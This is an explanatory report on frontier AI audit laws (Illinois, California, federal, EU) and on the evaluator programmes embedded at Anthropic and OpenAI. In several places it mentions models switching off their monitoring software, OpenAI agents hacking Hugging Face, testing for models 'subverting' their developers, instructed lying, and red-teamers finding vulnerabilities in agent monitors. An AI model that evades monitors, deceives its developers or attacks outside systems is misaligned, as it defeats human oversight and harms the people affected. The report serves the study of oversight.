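Safety testing can also look like misuse. Someone who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to ask it for that help, and the developer may detect the request and suspend the account. Harrington and Vermeulen found that few developers had an adequate appeals process. They also warned that developers' promises not to sue people who report flaws might be too weak to reassure researchers.

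The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and in some cases to versions with fewer safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws. But the code is voluntary and lets developers set the criteria for choosing evaluators. The promise may not cover a researcher who just opens an account and starts testing.

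American researchers have less legal protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime law, but the policy doesn't stop a company from suing them or closing their accounts. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to grant an exemption from the ban on bypassing digital locks to people who test AI models for bias and similar flaws.

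Harrington and Vermeulen recommend a programme in which an independent body decides who gets access. The EU's Digital Services Act already provides something similar for the largest online platforms and search engines, by letting approved researchers request internal data to study risks to society. Two research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, have used the act to ask Microsoft for data on how the public uses its Copilot assistant. Researchers don't need shares or a paid account to make such a request, but the AI product must belong to a service that the act covers.

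## Illinois and after: laws that set the threshold on the developer

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, whether or not a shareholder, supplier or customer asks for one. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the safety laws that California and New York already had for the same companies. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, and only five senators voted against it.

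Because the threshold depends on the developer's size, people who own no shares and have never used an AI model can still read the published findings. But they cannot demand an audit, choose its subject or use the act to sue a developer that skips one.

### Why the law tests both compute and revenue

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places the audit duty on "large frontier developers", which must meet two tests:

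- **Compute:** the company has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations.
- **Revenue:** the company and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. But a compute test alone could cover a university consortium with no money for auditors. Revenue roughly indicates whether a company can afford an audit, though a test based only on revenue would cover supermarket chains.

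The drawback of requiring both is that a rich company with nothing to sell can avoid an audit. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, has raised more than $3 billion and set out to build a superintelligent system before selling any products. If it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would meet the compute test but not the revenue test. It would have to report serious safety incidents but would not need an audit, even if it used the model internally for years.

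McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies the law will probably affect. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about nine times the law's revenue threshold. SpaceX easily meets the revenue test, since Anthropic alone pays it $15 billion a year, and it probably meets the compute test through its Grok models. Meta probably qualifies too. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the law applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, so none of these companies can avoid it by keeping its headquarters elsewhere.

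### What the Illinois auditor checks

The law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit duty starts a year later. A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days before the duty applies to it.

Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The act defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

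The auditor checks whether the developer has done what the act requires, including following its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough. Suppose testers find that a model can switch off the software monitoring it. The framework must describe how the developer manages the risk of models getting around oversight, but the developer decides how to respond. If the developer has committed in its framework to adding a second safeguard and releases the model without one, the auditor should report the breach. If it has committed only to having a manager consider the problem, a short meeting might be enough to comply.

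Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Under company law, owning stock entitles someone to ask for records, but in Illinois it disqualifies an auditor. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether an audit firm could work for Anthropic if its employees' pension fund held Anthropic shares. The auditor must also have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but does not need a state licence.

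The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can forbid copying or note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. The act does not expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or run experiments on a model.

The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
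- any material breaches, the reasons for them and how to prevent more
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must say what kind of material it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can also ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copies on the same grounds. Illinois lets the developer decide first what to redact and provides no special procedure for challenging that decision, whereas under German law a judge has the final say over what a special audit report leaves out.

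Developers will also have to register with the agency from January 2027. The version of the act that the Illinois Senate passed required privately held developers to name everyone who owns at least 5%, but listed developers only had to name owners of at least 50%. While OpenAI remains unlisted, it would have to name Microsoft. Anthropic, which is now listed, would not have to name Amazon or Google.

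The penalties are small for companies this size. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $1 million every 12 minutes. If a thorough audit cost more than $1 million, a developer could save money by skipping the first one, although it might lose customers because of the publicity. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

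### California, Congress and the European Commission

Other governments have chosen different thresholds and examiners. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. A U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create two tiers of large developer and have federally licensed private verifiers examine the higher tier. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate models itself.

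| Law | Developers it applies to | Examiner | Access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million of revenue in a year | Auditor the developer hires | Necessary materials | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No minimum size | Registered auditors | Depends on other laws or a contract | Signed |
| FRONTIER Act, lower tier | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Auditor the developer hires | Necessary materials, staff and systems | Proposed |
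| FRONTIER Act, higher tier | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Licensed verifier the developer hires | Unredacted materials, staff and systems | Proposed |
| EU AI Act | Any general-purpose model, with heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations | The Commission or experts it appoints | The model, including its source code | In force; enforcement powers began in August 2026 |

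California's new laws do not appear to require any frontier developer to be audited. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a version of the bill from before it was signed. In that version, a seven-member commission writes standards for auditing AI systems of every size, and AB 1405 provides a registry of auditors. One set of standards covers compliance with state law. A second, more demanding set covers assessments by "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in judging whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum. Failing to meet a standard does not in itself make a developer liable.

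Ramos reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the governor's office calls these the first such standards in the country. California's legislators had tried to require audits before. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, included an annual audit, but the final version did not. Legislators also dropped audit requirements from several other AI bills, according to the committee. Business groups opposing AB 1405 offered one explanation, calling the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and noting that the field had no agreed standards.

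California is therefore trying to establish an auditing profession before it requires audits, while Illinois is requiring audits from 2028 and hoping that there will be auditors to do them. The two approaches could fit together, because Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for AI safety, and California's commission could supply some. The July version of SB 813 requires the commission to be established by 1 July 2027, only six months before the first Illinois audits. The California Chamber of Commerce doubts that seven people could have enough expertise to write standards for every industry that uses AI.

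The federal proposal began in June 2026 as a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). According to the California committee's summary, the draft would have large developers hire a licensed verifier twice a year. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July, keeps the twice-yearly reports as a minimum but requires them only from companies in the higher tier, which would probably include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Companies in the lower tier would have an annual audit much like the one in Illinois.

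The higher tier's verifier has a harder job than the Illinois auditor because it must judge whether the framework is adequate. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A verifier could therefore fail a developer that had followed a weak framework perfectly. But the verifier would have to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass casualties, and competent verifiers could easily disagree.

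The federal verifier would also have more influence over what happens next:

1. It sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes first.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems.
3. The verifier has seven days to say whether those plans are good enough.
4. If the verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

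The Secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model, whereas Illinois' audit provisions don't let anyone stop a release. The federal penalties are also heavier, at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 says it would override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers. If so, passing it could cancel the Illinois audit requirement before or soon after it takes effect. Companies below the federal spending threshold but above Illinois' revenue threshold would then have no compulsory audit. Illinois handles overlapping laws by letting developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead, provided that law also requires independent audits.

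The European Commission can evaluate a model without waiting for the developer to hire an auditor. It can do so to check compliance with the AI Act when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can demand access through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's 2025 revenue, 3% would be about $138 million. But the Commission is not required to evaluate developers on any schedule, so a developer could go years without an evaluation.

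### Affiliates, split training and old thresholds

Illinois adds the revenue of every affiliate to the developer's own, so a developer cannot avoid the revenue test by putting the model in one company and the sales in another. An affiliate is any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or indirectly, so intermediate shell companies make no difference.

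A joint venture might still keep a developer under the revenue threshold. If four technology companies each owned 25% of a developer and none controlled it, the act would not count their revenue as affiliates' revenue. The act's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the attorney general could argue that the four companies together were the developer. The companies would reply that investing in a developer is not the same as training its models.

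The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is itself controlled that way. Read literally, this includes a grandparent company but not a parent that owns the developer directly. A court would probably try to avoid such a strange result, but Congress could remove the doubt by copying Illinois' phrase "directly or indirectly".

A developer can also escape the Illinois law temporarily, because the threshold test covers only the previous calendar year. A company that launched its first product in January 2028 and earned $2 billion that year would not qualify until January 2029, and its audit duty would start 90 days later, in April. The federal bill's test adds up the past 36 months and is repeated every month, so it would cover this company much sooner if the company had also spent enough on AI. It would also keep a company covered after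 one bad year.

The Illinois definition counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by dividing training into stages. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it would have used 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total and crossed the threshold.

But the act counts each model separately. A developer could train five models with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each and connect them behind a single chat window, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations in total without training a frontier model. The definition also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions, although giving a model more time to work on a problem can improve its answers considerably.

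Illinois law is less clear about a company that starts with someone else's model. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and a second company trains it further with another 2 × 10²⁵. The finished model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but neither company reached it alone. If the second company counts as having trained the whole model, a bank that slightly adjusts a very large free model for its call centre could also count as a frontier developer. If it does not, a developer could avoid audits by buying partly trained models from others.

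A law could draw the line as the European Commission's 2025 guidelines do, treating a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The second company in the example used 22%, so it would not count as a provider. A company could avoid a fixed threshold like this by stopping at 32%, but the rule would at least exempt the bank.

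The FRONTIER Act's broadest anti-avoidance wording is in its emergency powers, and its audit duties have no equivalent rule. Unless the order specifies otherwise, an order suspending a model also applies to any model made by modifying the original's weights. It binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knowingly joins them in the suspended activity. The developer therefore could not avoid the suspension by selling the model to a new company.

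Thresholds can also become outdated without anyone trying to evade them. Crowell & Moring says that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test would exclude many of these models' developers, but Illinois may still eventually require audits of models that have become ordinary.

Better training methods create the opposite problem. If a developer needed a third as much compute each year to build an equally capable model (a hypothetical rate), a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The new model would be just as dangerous but well below the threshold. If the developer's other models were also below the threshold, it would have no audit duty.

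Illinois' emergency management agency must publish a report every year from 2029, in which it can recommend changes to the act, but only legislators can change the thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce Department officials would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the aim is to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Officials would also have to consider improvements in training methods, though these are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. The European Commission can adjust its 10²⁵ threshold in either direction and can apply the heavier duties to a particular model below it, so it is better prepared for a small but dangerous model.

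### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both let developers choose and pay their own examiners. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea of licensed private verifiers to two scholars. Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments set safety outcomes and developers pay licensed private regulators to check them. Dean Ball argued for a version he calls "private governance". The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation and also sponsored SB 813.

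The case for private verification is reasonable. Legislators and officials understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and a detailed safety rule may be out of date before it takes effect. Private verifiers can change their tests quickly, pay enough to attract researchers, and compete to develop better methods. The government can concentrate on deciding which outcomes are acceptable and which verifiers to license.

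The objection is that developers are the verifiers' customers, and a developer that expects an audit to find problems will prefer a lenient verifier to one with better methods. Verifiers also know that a harsh report could lose them the client. Illinois forbids fees that depend on an audit's result, but a developer can still hire a different verifier the following year.

A simple calculation shows when leniency would pay. Let f be the annual fee from one client, d the extra chance of losing that client after a strict report, L the annual value of the verifier's licence, and q the chance that a lenient report costs the verifier its licence. A verifier that cares only about money will be lenient if

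d × f > q × L.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each client pays a verifier $10 million a year and that a strict report adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing that client. A strict report then costs the verifier an expected $3 million a year. A verifier with two such clients would lose $20 million a year if it lost its licence, so the government would need at least a 15% chance of catching leniency and revoking the licence to deter it. With ten clients, a 3% chance would be enough. A high developer threshold leaves verifiers with only a few possible clients, which makes each client matter more and the verifiers less independent.

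The FRONTIER Act requires private verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to report where their money comes from. The government can revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and the developer ignored it. Officials can also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. These measures raise q only if officials have the staff and expertise to recognise a lenient report, and the shortage of that expertise was a reason for using private verifiers.

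The bill also weakens licensed verifiers' incentive to be careful by protecting them from most lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would risk little more than losing its licence. Without some protection, though, few firms might accept the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them.

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay for the damage, so it has a direct reason to inspect developers carefully and charge reckless ones more. This is a better incentive than a verifier's fee, but an insurer with a $1 billion policy loses the same amount in a $100 billion disaster as in a $1 billion one, so it would have no financial reason to prevent the additional damage. Insurers also rely on records of past claims,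 and there are very few for AI catastrophes.

Some states are trying weaker versions of private verification. Connecticut's pilot allows up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. AI Frontiers says SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but the July version of the bill did not. Without that protection, a lenient certificate is less valuable, but developers also have less reason to volunteer for assessment.

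A regulator could address the objection more directly by assigning private auditors instead of letting developers choose them, much as German and Dutch courts appoint examiners. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed paying evaluators from government money or a pooled fund, so that none of them depended on a single developer. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed already makes large developers share the agency's costs of administering the act. Legislators could add auditors' fees to those costs and let the agency choose the auditors.

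## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI: access without a stake

Anthropic and OpenAI opened their internal systems to outside safety evaluators in autumn 2026, more than a year before Illinois will require any developer to hire an auditor. The evaluators received access by invitation and did not need to own shares, hold a supply contract or spend a minimum amount. Anthropic says its evaluators should own none of its equity, which is the opposite of a minimum-stake rule.

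Both programmes grew out of promises that the companies' chief executives made on 12 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. The first step in his plan was to embed outside evaluators in companies, with access like that of staff. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Agreeing on terms was harder. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

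### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems. METR is a Californian nonprofit that studies what AI models can do and how they might cause harm. Its team can see roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture (internal design).

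According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. It withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those working with Anthropic on separate projects.

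Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what is missing.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which adds the employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish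 after that.

Evaluators have to persuade Anthropic to move them up a tier, whereas an outsider can meet a shareholding test by buying a known number of shares.

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs adds that large banks get teams of resident examiners backed by decades of established procedure, whereas six people at Anthropic will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. He would still rather have the programme than not, and suggests treating it as a pilot.

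### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describe their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. A second assessment, whose scope the two sides were still discussing, will check whether OpenAI's monitoring systems can recognise such behaviour.
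- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough. In 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix unwanted behaviour.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's controls. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

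| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exclusions | Relevant training data, code, logs and some unreleased models, for agreed models, periods and questions |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Compute | No allowance reported | What Apollo needs for independent tests, according to OpenAI |
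| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but not just because the finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | No veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |

The limits on using what staff say could keep Apollo from learning about safety problems. Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that a model switched off its own monitoring software during training and wants to tell Apollo. If OpenAI has not approved the engineer, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, and an engineer worried about their job may keep quiet.

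If OpenAI has approved the engineer, Apollo can hear the engineer's full account. But it can publish the account only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from training logs. If the incident happened outside the agreed period, Apollo might not have those logs. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, though readers still wouldn't know what was left out.

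Some check of this kind is defensible, because employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story. Brundage and colleagues think companies should have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, as long as they cannot unduly influence the conclusions. But OpenAI can decide whether to confirm an account that is true but embarrassing, which goes further than correcting errors.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

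Apollo has less access than an ordinary employee, who can ask any colleague what went wrong last week, because its researchers have to choose from a list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work (WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

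Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has imposed different terms on each organisation. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article also cites a footnote in which OpenAI itself admits that METR's work will be narrower than METR proposed in October. METR had proposed giving outside investigators access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

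OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and request official statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

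Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, which seems fair. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. According to Mowshowitz, it did not mention Altman's pledge.

The new terms are still much better than those OpenAI set after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. The only outside investigators then were three researchers who spent six days at its offices, a combined total of at most 18 working days. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days between them over four months. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) also reports that the August investigators could pursue only seven agreed questions and could not query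 the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. According to Mother Jones, the investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Limited access can also be productive when the question is narrow. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. Neither exercise required anyone to read messages from across the whole company, though an investigation into why managers ignored a warning probably would.

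### Why the evaluators should own nothing

According to Clubic, Anthropic sets four requirements for embedded evaluators: deep expertise, real independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. It defines independence as having no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

A minimum-stake rule gives access only to people whose holding in the company is worth at least a set amount, while Anthropic's rule gives access only to people with no holding. Nobody can satisfy both, however low the minimum stake. If METR bought one $83 Anthropic share to secure the right to inspect records under Delaware law, it would no longer meet Anthropic's requirement. It therefore has to rely on its contract, and if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would have to buy a share before it could ask for board minutes.

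A minimum-stake rule requires a large holding as evidence that the person has a serious reason to ask for information. The no-equity rule bars evaluators from holding any stock, on the assumption that it would give them a reason to soften their findings. For example, an evaluator with $1 million of Anthropic stock would lose $100,000 by publishing a finding that lowered the share price by 10%.

Both assumptions can be right, because deciding that a company needs an examination is separate from carrying it out. Under German law, shareholders with a minimum stake can petition for a special audit, and a court chooses the auditor. The no-equity rule removes one source of bias from the evaluators, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can force either company to undergo an evaluation.

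### Testing the evaluators' independence

An evaluator needs to do more than own no stock in a developer to be independent of it. On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that set a broader minimum standard. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's three conditions are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that they should not have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator should not accept any reward that depends on its findings.

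METR does well on these conditions. It runs on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies among METR's funders. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

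Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies also give METR access to models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The access and tokens are not a fee, and there is no sign that they depend on favourable results. But METR could not do this kind of work without the companies' cooperation, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

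The consulting company Accenture is much harder to call independent. Its AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and Anthropic will fund the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic's five-year share would be about 14 times what METR raised in six months.

Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits when clients trust products like Claude. Plushcap's *Jay Kreps appointed to Anthropic's Board of Directors*, an index of Anthropic's posts, lists a March 2024 announcement that Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Accenture were teaming up to build "trusted solutions for enterprises". If that business is still significant, Accenture fails the letter's second condition. Even if it owns no Anthropic stock, it could fall short of Anthropic's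 standard, because an evaluator that Anthropic pays directly depends on it financially to at least some degree.

Anthropic's best defence is that the arrangement is temporary and open to competition. Anthropic proposed in June that pooled or government money should eventually pay for this work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* notes that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic will use other evaluators and Accenture will work for other developers. Accenture would still depend on the industry even if it had several clients.

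Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face in October. Hugging Face hosts models that compete with Claude, so it might gain from a damaging report. It also has recent experience of what happens when a developer loses control of its agents, although that developer was OpenAI. Before starting work, Hugging Face and its owners would need to disclose any business with Anthropic, because an evaluator without Anthropic stock is hardly independent if its parent company has some.

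At OpenAI, Goodfire will help debug training and improve models as well as assess them, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. This may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an external audit, because Goodfire would be judging work it had helped to improve.

Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards that would help with all these organisations. Evaluators would disclose their financial relationships, people would wait for a period before moving between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a favourable auditor. METR, Apollo and Transluce employ some of the paper's authors, so the paper is partly a proposal by auditors about their own profession. That is a reason to read its case for more audits carefully, but the safeguards would constrain those organisations too.

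### Four levels of assurance

How much access an audit needs depends on how sure its readers want to be. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At that level, auditors rely heavily on the company's word and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system.

AAL-2 is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At this level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take progressively less for granted. Neither level is feasible yet, but the paper recommends that leading companies start trying them out.

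No one has officially graded the autumn programmes. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, because its team can follow leads across the company. Apollo will see unreleased models and training data, but OpenAI must agree to the questions and choose the staff, so Apollo's access looks more like a deep version of AAL-1. An AAL-4 audit would rule out serious deception, which neither arrangement could do.

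Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the software around them. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it when those assumptions no longer hold. Apollo's reports could therefore be out of date soon after its four months end, unless OpenAI keeps letting evaluators in.

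Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means. They classify access by what evaluators can do with the model, what information they receive and how long they have. This classification makes programmes easier to compare, but it doesn't show how much an audit improves when a developer grants more access.

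### What access, data and compute each contribute

Goyal and colleagues measured this with simulated audits. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to play the auditor, and varied three resources:

- access (ℓ), from a model's final answer to its numerical scores and then its hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output
- data (n), the number of questions or transcripts available
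- compute (p), which they measured by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the probe

For each combination, they recorded the best performance, P(ℓ, n, p). All the combinations that satisfy

P(ℓ, n, p) = c

are equally good for an audit of quality c. If one of them has little access but plenty of data, and another has the opposite, the auditor can trade one resource for the other.

The first simulated audit measured fairness. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which are models that sort cases into two categories. The probe had to estimate the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups of people:

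gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|.

It received between 4 and 100 queries per estimate and had between 500 and 200,000 parameters. Its score was the average error in its estimates.

In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different one. The researchers trained another 1,500 classifiers and made the swaps hard to spot by choosing a similar query that produced the opposite answer. The probe had between 1 and 1,400 queries per model and up to 100,000 parameters.

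The third audit tested for lies by four open language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, and its instructions sometimes told it to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie only if the model misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe had between about 1,200 and 30,000 parameters and was given between 100 and 3,000 transcripts, without the instructions.

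Goyal and colleagues measured performance in the second and third audits by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Audit | More access | More data | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cuts it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
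| Swapped answers | Adds 0.08 for the score, 0.06 for the last hidden layer and 0.05 for the first | Helps up to about 100 queries | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | Adds 0.13 for the last hidden layer and at most 0.01 for each deeper one | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 for a probe 25 times larger |

An auditor needs little access to a model's internals to measure its fairness gap, because the gap depends on the model's answers. With 100 queries and a large probe, the answers alone gave quite accurate estimates. Someone with an ordinary account could do a similar audit if the developer allowed enough queries.

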